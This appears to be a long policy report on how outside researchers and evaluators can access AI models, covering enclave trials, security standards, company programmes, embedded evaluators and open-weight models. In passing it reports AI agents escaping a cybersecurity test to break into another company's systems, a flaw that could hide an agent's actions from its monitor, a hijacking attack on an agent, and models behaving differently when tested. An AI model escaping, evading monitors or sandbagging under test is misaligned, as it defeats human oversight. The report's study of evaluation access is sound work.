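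Beers and Toner conclude that companies can no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive reasons to refuse outside research. This conclusion was premature in early 2025, when the only evidence on language models came from a public model, five public questions and an exposed architecture. Their stronger point is that in every OpenMined deployment up to then, the system's owner could refuse any question, and that better technology does not change this. They suggest legislation requiring companies to co-operate with important research, much as Article 40(4) does for the platforms.

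### A trial with real secrets

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes the aim as keeping the model's weights from the evaluators and the test prompts from Google. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested the model with prompts that MLCommons, which publishes AI benchmarks, had held in reserve and never shown to any model. The prompts covered hazards such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then ran a separate test with its own prompts, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.

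OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. AVERI decrypted the responses, and its staff judged them. This reverses the arrangement at a research data centre, where the host reads everything before it leaves. A host that can't see the results has to protect itself by checking the program before it runs.

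Checking the program is harder when the code is secret. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way round this. Most of the code that runs a model consists of calls to open-source functions, such as one that adds two arrays of numbers. The two sides agree on a list of functions that cannot send data out of the enclave. Software then confirms that the secret parts of the code call only functions on the list, so the other side doesn't need to read them.

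Google did not fully meet this condition in the trial. Rewriting Gemini's software to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so AVERI agreed to go ahead even though nobody outside Google could inspect all the code. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the attestation. Breaking a hardware enclave is supposed to require collusion between the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer, but here Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner. The evaluators therefore had to put considerable trust in the company they were hiding their prompts from. The prompts were still better protected than if the evaluators had sent them to Google in plain text.

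Trask, Messing and colleagues do not report scores, running times or costs. They say that legal agreements, code review and co-ordination between people delayed the work more than computing speed did, which matches the experience of 2024. *Auditor in a box* calls such difficulties process problems and argues that they arise however much the parties trust each other.

Google calls the model "frontier class", but it ran on a single H100 GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The largest models need many GPUs, and the team has not yet tried this. The evaluators also had only black-box access, as they would through an ordinary API, though the trial gave them secrecy that such an API could not.

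### Pour Demain's design for seeing inside a model

Evaluators want white-box access partly because a model may behave differently when it detects a test (Apollo Research, 2026). Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, has designed a system to provide some of this access. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, which appears to describe the same design, targets properties that prompting can't reliably reveal, such as suppressed abilities or dangerous knowledge that a developer failed to remove.

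The design has three layers. The hardware enclave holds the model. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives the evaluator readings from inside the model without revealing the raw weights. A final layer controls what leaves the enclave and limits how much anyone could reconstruct from those outputs. This layer serves as output review, which the Gemini trial did not have. Companies could choose among three ways of deploying the system, depending on whom they were willing to trust. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* describes the hardware as ready for production but says the interface still needs to be built and tested.

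Pour Demain has tested part of the idea using vllm-lens, an interpretability library from the UK AISI. McCann-Sayles and Verma, whose company hosted the test, report that it used eight H200 GPUs to run GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion weights. GLM-5.1 is also an open-weight model, and SemiAnalysis notes that its developer released it under the permissive MIT licence.

The enclave made interpretability work 33 to 38 per cent slower, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for ordinary use of a model. The difference comes from how GPUs receive their instructions. Producing one word fragment, or token, takes hundreds of instructions from the main processor. Software normally records the whole sequence once and replays it with a single instruction. Interpretability tools add hooks, short pieces of Python that copy out the activations as each layer runs. A replay skips the Python, so the tools have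 to turn off the recording and send every instruction separately. The enclave encrypts traffic between the main processor and the GPU, so each extra message adds a delay.

Most of the slowdown comes from the interpretability tool and would occur without an enclave. In one set of measurements, an ordinary run took 0.445 seconds. Adding the tool raised this to 1.567 seconds, and moving the run into an enclave raised it to 2.168 seconds. A researcher studying an open-weight model with the same tool on their own machines would already work at less than a third of normal speed. Moving that work into an enclave would lengthen a three-hour job to about four hours, which most researchers could tolerate. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that keeping the recording for layers without hooks would recover some of the lost time.

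Evaluators could work with activations and gradients, and could see which of a model's specialised sub-networks, called experts, handled each token. McCann-Sayles and Verma do not list fine-tuning among the design's functions, so an evaluator who needed it would need another arrangement.

The table compares these trials with *Attestable Audits* (2025), an earlier prototype that ran common benchmarks inside a hardware enclave.

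| Trial | Model | Weights | What the testers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, 2024 | GPT-2 | Open | Asked questions about biology |
| *Attestable Audits*, 2025 | Llama-3.1 | Open | Ran common benchmarks |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Open | Recorded activations |
| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Closed | Sent secret prompts and read the answers |

The only trial here that used a closed model gave no access to its internals, and the only one that recorded activations used a model that anyone can download. A weight access scheme for interpretability researchers would have to let them record activations from a closed model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly notes that the secure auditing infrastructure in place falls short of what is possible.

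### Research by trial and error

Benchmarks suit an enclave because researchers can finish the program before they see any results. Interpretability research rarely works this way. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the difference between a true statement and a lie. She records activations for 200 statements and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to tell the two kinds apart. It gets 95 per cent right, which is high enough to make her suspicious, and she finds that the lies in her sample were longer. She rewrites them and accuracy falls to 70 per cent, so she tries six other layers. One looks promising, and she alters the activations there to see whether the model starts lying, but the change is too large and the model produces gibberish. This might all take one afternoon, and she could not have written the later programs in advance because they depended on the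 earlier results.

In the trials, both parties had to approve the code before it ran. An enclave enforces this with a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the software. Changing a single character produces a different hash, so a corrected program no longer matches the approved one. If the parties took 28 minutes to agree on each new version, as in the OpenMined pilot, 20 versions would take more than nine hours, with staff from both organisations on the call throughout. At one working day per version, they would take four weeks. Approvals would presumably get faster with practice, but the need to protect real secrets would slow them down.

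Debugging is also harder in an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains that hardware enclaves disable debugging features such as breakpoints and traces so that nobody can monitor or alter a program while it runs. Interpretability researchers routinely monitor and alter a model as it runs. They can still build hooks into the approved program, as Pour Demain did, but they can't open a debugger when a hook fails, and they may need permission to export even an error message.

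Mock assets help with some of this. A researcher can use a mock model to discover that her code expects 4,000 numbers where the real model produces 8,000. But if the mock's weights are invented, she can't use it to discover that the lies were too long or that the effect is in another layer. She needs a trained model for that, so an open-weight model would be better for rehearsal.

Despite the complaints about them, research data centres handle exploratory work better than the hardware trials did. An economist in the locked room can run 40 regressions in an afternoon without asking anyone, and staff review only the results she wants to take out. The centre can allow this because it has vetted her and controls the room. The hardware trials were meant to work without that kind of trust, and used code approval instead. A company that admitted vetted researchers to a secure data enclave could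 let them experiment freely and check the results at the end. Whether it would want to depends on how much damage it thinks a single bad program could do.

### What the SL5 rules would allow

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* would bar unapproved programs from accessing the weights of the most dangerous models. It describes protections against the most capable state intelligence services, and its task force wants AI companies to be able to adopt these protections by 2028 or 2029. The standard covers only models above a capability threshold that each company sets. It places training, fine-tuning and interpretability inside weight enclaves, the isolated subnetworks that hold the weights. All code must be tested and signed before it enters an enclave, and interactive coding environments are prohibited there, so a researcher couldn't explore a model in a Python notebook.

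The draft also calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave. It gives no number, but asks companies to set the limit so low that stealing the weights would take impracticably long. A rough calculation shows what this would mean for research. At two bytes per weight, a model the size of GLM-5.1 takes up about 1.5 terabytes. A limit that stretched its theft over a year would let out about 4 gigabytes a day. Now suppose a model has 80 layers, each 8,000 numbers wide, and stores each number in two bytes:

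8,000 × 80 × 2 bytes = 1.28 megabytes of activations per token

The activations for a million tokens, or several novels' worth of text, take up 1.28 terabytes and would take over ten months to export. A single layer's activations would take four days if nobody else used the connection. A finished probe, with one number for each of the layer's 8,000 activations, would take less than a second. Researchers could therefore export most of what they would publish, but not the full set of activations behind it.

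The next table applies the two rules to some common tasks.

| Task | What crosses the boundary | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Run a fixed benchmark | Prompts in, scores out | Good |
| Apply a finished probe to new prompts | Signed code and prompts in, scores out | Good |
| Fine-tune on chosen examples, then test | Signed code and data in, scores out | Possible |
| Develop a method by trial and error | New code in after every result | Poor |
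| Copy activations to study elsewhere | Terabytes out | None |

Even the tasks that fit could conflict with another rule in the draft, which requires companies to hold all outside data in a staging area and screen it for adversarial content. That includes jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get round a model's safety training, and safety testers often bring such prompts. Staff could review the flagged prompts and let them through, but then the company would have read the questions that a double-blind test is supposed to hide from it.

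Outside researchers would also have to travel if the SL5 draft were applied to them as written, a burden that remote access removed in Britain. The SL5 network has no connection to external networks, and its terminals are in secure zones where phones and other wireless devices are banned. Anyone without the highest clearance needs a continuous escort, which research data centres don't require. The draft does not set out a scheme for outsiders, and a company might offer them its less dangerous models under looser rules.

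The most promising compromise is for the company to approve tools instead of each experiment. It could test and sign one program that records activations at a chosen layer, adds a chosen pattern to them, or trains a probe. Researchers could then call these functions from outside the weight enclave as often as they liked and in any order. The SL5 draft allows API access across the enclave boundary and supports rapid prototyping in the wider network around the weight enclaves. Pour Demain's interface follows a similar principle. The researcher looking for lies could do her whole afternoon's work this way if the functions she needed were available. A researcher inventing a new kind of analysis would still have to wait for the company to approve it.

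The draft warns that approved functions also allow composition attacks, in which someone combines individually authorised operations to smuggle data out, and that current hardware has no mechanism to prevent them. Letting researchers combine functions more freely makes the instrument more useful to them but harder to secure. AI companies will have to settle this trade-off for their own staff too, because the ban on interactive coding in weight enclaves also applies to employees who do interpretability research.

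## AI companies' access programmes for outside researchers

AI companies can let outsiders study a closed model without an enclave. Academics can apply for free or discounted use of a model through the same API that paying customers use. A few organisations that specialise in testing models get much deeper access, usually because the company has invited them. These arrangements are the most direct evidence available on how AI researchers respond when a company controls access, although neither is a weight access scheme open to any qualified researcher.

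### What researchers said they needed

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager tried to establish how much model access outside researchers need. They drew up a taxonomy of the ways a researcher can use a model, then used a literature survey and interviews to see which mattered most. Because needs varied greatly across research areas, they looked for the minimum access sufficient for each kind of work.

A survey of the literature is biased here, because researchers can only publish work that their access allowed. If nobody outside a company could compute gradients on its best model, no outside paper would report doing so, and a count of papers would make gradients look unimportant. Interviews partly correct for this by including projects people couldn't do. But like the survey answers about the US research data centres, they can't show how many researchers would actually apply.

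### Depth, information and time

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy for a narrower group, evaluators who test models for dangerous capabilities. They compiled it from companies' published evaluation reports, existing standards, the research literature and discussions with experts. It treats access to the model as one of three things an evaluator needs, along with information about the model and enough time.

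Even black-box access can include much more than a paying customer gets. A company can let evaluators read the model's unedited reasoning, switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers, or query a "helpful-only" version that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. Grey-box access adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and a limited view of the model's internal states. With white-box access, evaluators can also change those states and fine-tune the model towards any goal they can express as a loss function.

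Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 500 attempts on average. An evaluator with black-box access who asks 500 times has a 37 per cent chance of never seeing it:

(1 − 0.002)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

Grey-box access can show an evaluator the probability of each word fragment in a model's answer. If the answer has three fragments, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the evaluator can multiply them to get the probability of the whole answer, 0.002, without repeated sampling. This works only for wordings that the evaluator thinks to check.

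Information about a model helps evaluators interpret ambiguous results. A model that fails to answer a question about pathogens may not know the answer, or it may have hidden instructions not to reply. An evaluator who has read those instructions can tell the difference. Charnock and colleagues also list details of the training data, the company's own test results and its safety measures. They combine depth of access and information into three levels.

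| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They believe these levels match three standards in the EU's code of practice, which range from "best practice" to "more innovative" methods, though the code doesn't specify what each standard requires.

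Time has been the scarcest of the three. Outside evaluators had one week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, about a quarter of the 20 business days in the code. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually find only the obvious problems, because they can't design new tests or repeat failed ones. Over a longer period, though, the company may change the model so much before release that the evaluators have tested the wrong version.

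### What academics could apply for in 2024

The best baseline for ordinary researchers is *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (Harrington and Vermeulen, 2024), which the Mozilla Foundation supported. Harrington and Vermeulen examined the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Cohere, Midjourney and Inflection and interviewed researchers, mostly in March and April 2024, then updated the policy details that August.

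Four of the six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Inflection) let researchers apply for subsidised use of their APIs. Applicants had to describe themselves and their project. Anthropic reviewed applications about every four weeks, and OpenAI took four to six weeks. Both were a little faster than single-agency reviews of applications for US statistical data, which averaged 53 days in 2025, and much faster than getting access to the US research data centres, including the time for security clearance. Harrington and Vermeulen found it somewhat unclear how the companies chose among applicants, and warned that companies could favour research that suited their own priorities or threatened their business less.

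US-based researchers could also apply to the National AI Research Resource pilot, a publicly funded programme run by the National Science Foundation. OpenAI gave it $1.25 million in credits for work on safety, evaluation and social effects. Microsoft gave $20 million in computing credits and access to models including OpenAI's GPT-4. Anthropic also gave credits, but not for research on model safety.

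Credits reduce a cost that can be high, because evaluators often have to send the same prompts many times and may need a more expensive account to do it. But credits do little to give researchers deeper access. Many of the APIs allowed prompting and fine-tuning, though researchers often could not get the base model, the version before a company trains it to behave like an assistant. Researchers also could not always tell what they were testing. A company may change the filters around a model without announcing it, so repeating an experiment can produce a different result from what appears to be the same model. Google and Cohere labelled their model versions clearly, and Google also said when it would withdraw each one. This information can matter more to a doctoral student than speed, because a thesis takes years and examiners may ask for an experiment to be run again.

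To show how researchers responded to these programmes, a company would have to report how many people applied, were accepted, used their credits and published, because review times don't measure that response. If it reported only the number accepted, an outsider couldn't tell whether a small programme had attracted little interest or had turned most applicants away. Outsiders would also need publication counts to tell whether the access was deep enough to be useful.

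Even complete figures would be a poor guide to demand for a weight access scheme. Researchers who don't get free credits can still buy the same black-box access, so applications reflect demand for funding as much as demand for access. Researchers who need a closed model's activations cannot buy that access, and they may never appear in the figures because a programme that only lets them prompt the model gives them no reason to apply.

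### Account bans and legal risk

Safety researchers often try to make a model produce material its owner forbids, such as instructions for a weapon. They look to the company just like people who want the instructions. All six companies prohibited harmful content, and most monitored users to enforce the rules. A study by Longpre and colleagues, which Harrington and Vermeulen cite, found that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended the accounts of people doing public-interest research. Midjourney closed several paid accounts without a refund after their users tested whether its image generator would reproduce copyrighted material.

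Enforcement seems to have been rare, but a ban can end a project halfway through, as the suspensions at the Bureau of Labor Statistics did, and only some companies offered a way to appeal. Researchers also worried about the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to use a computer without authorisation and lets companies sue. In *Van Buren* (2021) the Supreme Court narrowed the law, making liability depend on whether a person was entitled to access the information, regardless of their purpose. A researcher who types a forbidden prompt into their own account has arguably broken the terms of service without gaining unauthorised access. Harrington and Vermeulen consider the legal position unclear enough to deter some research. In 2024 only OpenAI and Anthropic explicitly promised not to pursue researchers who looked for security flaws in good faith, and it was uncertain whether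 any company's promise covered safety testing.

This evidence does not show how many researchers the risk has deterred. But a controlled setting could give researchers more freedom to test models than an ordinary account does. For a public hacking event in 2023, four companies supplied versions of their models that participants could use without being banned for inappropriate prompts. Participants worked on secure laptops and had a procedure for reporting their findings, and in return they could test far more freely than at home. A weight access scheme could use the same arrangement, with the host agreeing to the tests beforehand and the researcher accepting supervision.

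### Testing by invitation

The largest documented change since 2024 has been in the access companies give to organisations they choose. In late 2023 the UK AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reached voluntary agreements to test models from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and Meta before release. But Harrington and Vermeulen report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released new models without giving it access. Companies feared that other governments would demand the same, and wanted to know more about how the institute ran its tests and how long they would take.

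Access became more regular after that. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that the institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. OpenAI stated in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. It said those it worked with included the British and American government institutes and three independent groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs.

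Early access can improve the results. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation studied ChatGPT Agent, a system that operates websites for its user, before release and attacked it afterwards. The centre found two security flaws that it at first thought nobody could exploit. After further analysis, it combined them with a method of hijacking the agent in an attack that worked about half the time. A researcher with only a week and no knowledge of the system's design might well have stopped at the first conclusion.

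METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, is the best known of the independent groups. Its *Featured Research* states that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although companies provide access to their models and free use of them. METR's work therefore depends on companies continuing to give it access.

### The promise of employee-like access

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, after details of the attack became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed to placing independent evaluators inside his company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match this and spoke of "employee-like access".

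Anthropic announced its first arrangement a month later. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, so it wants evaluators to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* gives the terms. Six METR employees have desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the model's architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR may dispute the redactions in public without revealing what they cover.

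Anthropic is developing three tiers of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation that is reviewing the section on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in this tier. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Only METR is in the highest tier so far.

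METR has since published two reviews of the August risk report, on 20 October and 5 November, according to its website. They continue a series that METR began in 2025, so they don't show what the embedded team has been able to do with its new access.

OpenAI had already tried a smaller version from 21 July to 11 August, when METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one person to test the system that monitors OpenAI's agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI staff accompanied the evaluators on site and that the evaluators' company-issued devices never left the building. The evaluators found several vulnerabilities, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions. OpenAI received a 61-page report, but only a broad summary was made public.

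On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares the terms of two of these pilots with those of the earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Team and length | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | One person each, three weeks | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | A broad summary, with no right to disclose redactions |
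| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people | Close to that of internal risk assessors | No company veto, and METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Agreed models, periods and questions, including training data and unfinished versions | Two reports, from which OpenAI may request redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Selected models and the company's alignment tests | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

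METR's new assessment at OpenAI concerns misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run.

These terms fall well short of what Altman promised. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, as pointing out that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo's staff may talk to people OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist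 for such assessments, that assessors may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of groups but notes that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its safety commitments. He also quotes a former OpenAI safety researcher who recalled watching outside auditors bargain with the company for small improvements in access, weeks after Altman had promised far more. The researcher had first-hand knowledge but also a possible grievance, because OpenAI had recently dismissed them.

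Goodfire's arrangement with OpenAI is the most relevant to weight access schemes. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, and it will send researchers to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models with its own software. OpenAI keeps these models closed, whereas outsiders in the hardware enclave trials recorded activations only from models that anyone could download. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns, but its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to monitor training and fix unwanted behaviour. A company has an obvious reason to open its models to people who will help improve them, but that reason doesn't extend to academics pursuing their own questions.

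### The security case for heavy conditions

The companies are not simply being difficult. The report by Hurel and colleagues comes from RUSI, a British defence think tank, which held three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts in all. It identifies seven risks in giving outsiders access to closed models:

- theft of the model
- reconstruction of its capabilities by someone who doesn't have the weights
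- manipulation of the model
- ways round its safety measures
- accidental exposure of sensitive material
- stolen login details
- access that continues after it should have ended

The report rates the severity of each risk for six types of access, from simple queries to model internals and computing infrastructure. It then assigns precautions to the company, the evaluator or both. The precautions follow ordinary security principles, such as giving people only the access they need and only for as long as they need it.

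Charnock and colleagues describe three risks of giving evaluators access. An evaluator with a helpful-only model could misuse it to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This risk is also why Anthropic does not share its architecture with METR. Finally, an attacker who obtained an evaluator's notes on how to get past a model's filters could follow them to do the same.

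Google supported the RUSI project, and frontier AI companies took part in the workshops, as did people with reasons to want wider access, including Harrington, Vermeulen and Trager. The severity ratings are expert judgements, not counts of how often outside evaluators have caused harm, and Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that publicly known risks may differ from actual ones. The report makes a good case for precautions in general, but it can't establish how strict any particular precaution should be.

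Security also justifies some of the conditions better than others. Keeping company devices in the building makes theft and accidental exposure less likely, and a fixed end date prevents access from continuing indefinitely. Control over publication is harder to defend on security grounds. According to CNA, Anthropic and OpenAI sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared for their trade secrets. Some redactions will protect those secrets, but a company that chooses which employees an evaluator may interview can also steer the evaluator away from bad news. Meta has the same conflict of interest. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed not to withhold information from Apollo merely because it was unfavourable. This promise is useful, but outsiders will find it hard to check because OpenAI may also limit how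 much of the supporting evidence Apollo publishes.

Supervision also takes up the company's time, because staff have to accompany visitors, answer their questions and review what they want to publish. A company might manage this for a dozen people from trusted organisations, but supervising several hundred academics would need something like the permanent staff of a statistical agency.

### Why a doctoral student might refuse the same terms

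METR and Apollo exist to evaluate the models of particular companies. If METR wants to know whether Anthropic's systems are safe, it can't substitute another company's model, so it has to accept Anthropic's terms or give up the question. A doctoral student studying how language models represent lies can usually choose another model or another topic.

An organisation can also divide the work among several people. Apollo Research is committing six people for four months, which equals two years of one person's work, or half of a four-year doctorate. Apollo could also negotiate the terms of its access. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. METR published its own proposals for embedded evaluation, including private interviews with staff, while it was in talks with the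 companies. A student would more likely have to accept or refuse a standard contract.

Secrecy would also be harder on a student than on an organisation like METR. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR's embedded team works apart even from METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. A student under a similar rule might be unable to discuss the results with a supervisor. METR can publish a conclusion without all of the evidence and rely partly on its reputation, but a student's examiner or journal reviewer will want to see the evidence. OpenAI's protocols also include cooling-off periods. If these restrict where an assessor can work next, they would most affect someone about to look for a first job.

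The organisations that have signed up are also a selected group, because companies approached them and they accepted. Groups that found the terms unacceptable are missing from the list, as discouraged economists are from the records of the research data centres. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve individual members of the assessors' teams, which narrows the selection further.

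Some students would accept heavy conditions if they got enough in return. People take internships at AI companies knowing they may not be able to publish everything they do, because an internship brings a salary, colleagues and perhaps a job. An access programme with the same secrecy but none of those benefits would be much less attractive. Anthropic's lowest tier is probably nearest to what an academic could expect, since it suits narrow projects by people the company doesn't yet know well. At present, evaluators in that tier need Anthropic's approval to publish, so a student who joined it would be giving the company a veto over part of a thesis.

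## Open-weight models as the alternative to an enclave

A doctoral student who rejects a company's terms can download a capable open-weight model and start recording its activations the same day. Economists rarely had such a good alternative to confidential records, and for some the best option was to use another country's records.

The student's research question determines what she gives up by using an open-weight model instead of an enclave. Computing power also limits her, because the largest open models need more hardware than many university groups own.

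### How much research already uses open models

Outsiders who study models' internals have had little choice but to use open-weight models, because commercial APIs make such work practically infeasible on closed ones, as Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) note in *eDIF*.

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) reports which open-weight models interpretability researchers were using. It lists the largest such model in each of 184 papers from an earlier survey of the field, with the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent used models that scored below 40 per cent. Only a small group studied models that scored 70 per cent or more, although better open models had become available.

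This count depends on which papers the earlier survey included, and where a model had no recorded score, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues estimated one from similar models. The count stops in 2024, and researchers may have moved to stronger models since. It also doesn't measure the share of safety research that uses closed models. That share is probably substantial for work on behaviour, which needs only prompts and answers. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) cites several surveys showing that the use of closed models in research is common and in many cases growing.

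Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that researchers kept using weak models because of the engineering and hardware that stronger ones require. The most capable open model when they wrote was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Its 405 billion weights take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a research group would need at least eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs just to load them. The group would also have to write code that splits the model across those GPUs while still letting researchers access the model's internals.

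But some researchers may have used small models because small models were enough. They are quick to experiment on, and a new method is easier to judge on a model that earlier papers have already studied closely. If this is the main reason, few interpretability researchers would apply for access to a closed model, since most didn't use even the best free model. A weight access scheme that supplied computing power might attract many of them if the main reason is instead a lack of hardware.

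### When an open model is good enough

Michaelov and colleagues set out which kinds of scientific claim each type of model can support. They define a closed model as a system that takes in text, processes it by a hidden procedure and returns text, so their analysis covers chat windows and APIs but not enclaves. The last column of the table extends their reasoning to a weight access scheme.

| Aim of the research | Closed model, text only | Open-weight model | Closed model in a weight access scheme |
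|---|---|---|---|
| Show that some model can do a task | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure how a model behaves | Only if the version stays fixed | Yes | Yes, while the host keeps that version |
| Compare models | Only if researchers can also separate the model from the software around it | Yes | Difficult if the models belong to different companies |
| Explain behaviour from a model's outputs | Only if the company also releases more information | Yes | Probably |
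| Explain behaviour from a model's internals | No | Sometimes | Sometimes, depending on the tools allowed |

An open-weight model is a full substitute for enclave access when a researcher's claim is about a method or about language models in general. Suppose a student invents a faster way to find the activations that accompany a lie. To show that it works, she needs a model that lies and whose internals she can inspect, and it hardly matters who made it. She can strengthen the claim by repeating the test on three or four open models from different developers. In a weight access scheme, she would have to apply to each company separately, and she might not be allowed to take activations out of one enclave to compare them with those from another.

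Open models have an even greater advantage for replication. Michaelov and colleagues describe a test of recognising prime numbers on which the performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 varied by up to 60 per cent between their March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can now repeat the GPT-3.5 part of that test, because both versions are unavailable. A downloaded model does not change, but its developer might replace or withdraw the public version, so Michaelov and colleagues advise researchers to note where and when they obtained it and to keep a copy if they can.

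Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, stress that a developer can't take back weights it has released. They count this as a risk because the developer can't then stop people from misusing the weights. But it also protects researchers from the kind of suspension that ended projects at the Bureau of Labor Statistics in 2025.

Tse and colleagues also cite the International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment of the scientific evidence, as saying that open release lets researchers with fewer resources build on existing systems and that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk. The first claim is narrower and easier to accept. Z.AI, one of the two partners behind their framework, releases open-weight models and has an interest in the second claim.

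Open weights are not always enough to explain a model's internals. A researcher who finds a pattern in the activations may want to know which training examples produced it, and most developers of open-weight models don't publish their training data. A company could offer that data inside an enclave, along with versions of the model saved during training. OpenAI has agreed to give Apollo Research some access of this kind. For questions about how training shapes a model, a weight access scheme could therefore be better than either an open-weight model or an API.

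### When it isn't

Studying an open-weight model cannot establish how a particular closed model behaves. If a hospital wants to know whether its commercial assistant gives worse advice when it detects a test, evidence from another company's open-weight model can show only that such behaviour is possible.

Access to the weights may not settle the question either. Michaelov and colleagues explain that a commercial system usually wraps the model in hidden instructions, filters, web search and other software, and that outsiders can't tell which part produced a given answer. They call this the credit assignment problem. A researcher with only the weights could explain what the model does but not how the product behaves. To study the assistant in the hospital, she would need the surrounding software too.

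Open models are also only a partial substitute for studying a company's safeguards. Work on open models has taught researchers a good deal about how safety training fails, for example that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. But researchers can't use an open model to check whether the filters on a company's servers catch requests for help with a weapon. Tse and colleagues note that companies can also add watermarks and other labels as a closed model produces its output, but anyone running an open model can leave these out.

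Researchers also can't use open models to study behaviour that appears only in the most capable closed ones, though this gap is usually temporary. Fleming, Hackett and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community*, consider open models "not an equivalent substitute" for the best closed ones, and less useful in practice for theoretical physics. They are physicists who want AI as a tool, and their judgement is informal. Still, if an open model can't solve a problem, researchers can't use it to study how models solve that problem.

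Extrapolating from weaker models is risky because a model's internal workings can change abruptly as it learns, as Michaelov and colleagues point out. A researcher who finds no sign of deliberate deception in an open model can't assume that a stronger closed model has none. She may be able to look for it in an open model of similar strength several months later, which would be soon enough for a thesis but too late for anyone deciding whether the closed model is safe to release.

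### The National Deep Inference Fabric

Researchers who want to study a large open model but can't run it can use the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that keeps open models loaded on shared GPUs and lets researchers work on the models' internals remotely. Northeastern University developed it with a $9 million award from the National Science Foundation, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. NDIF resembles a weight access scheme in almost every respect except that the weights are not secret.

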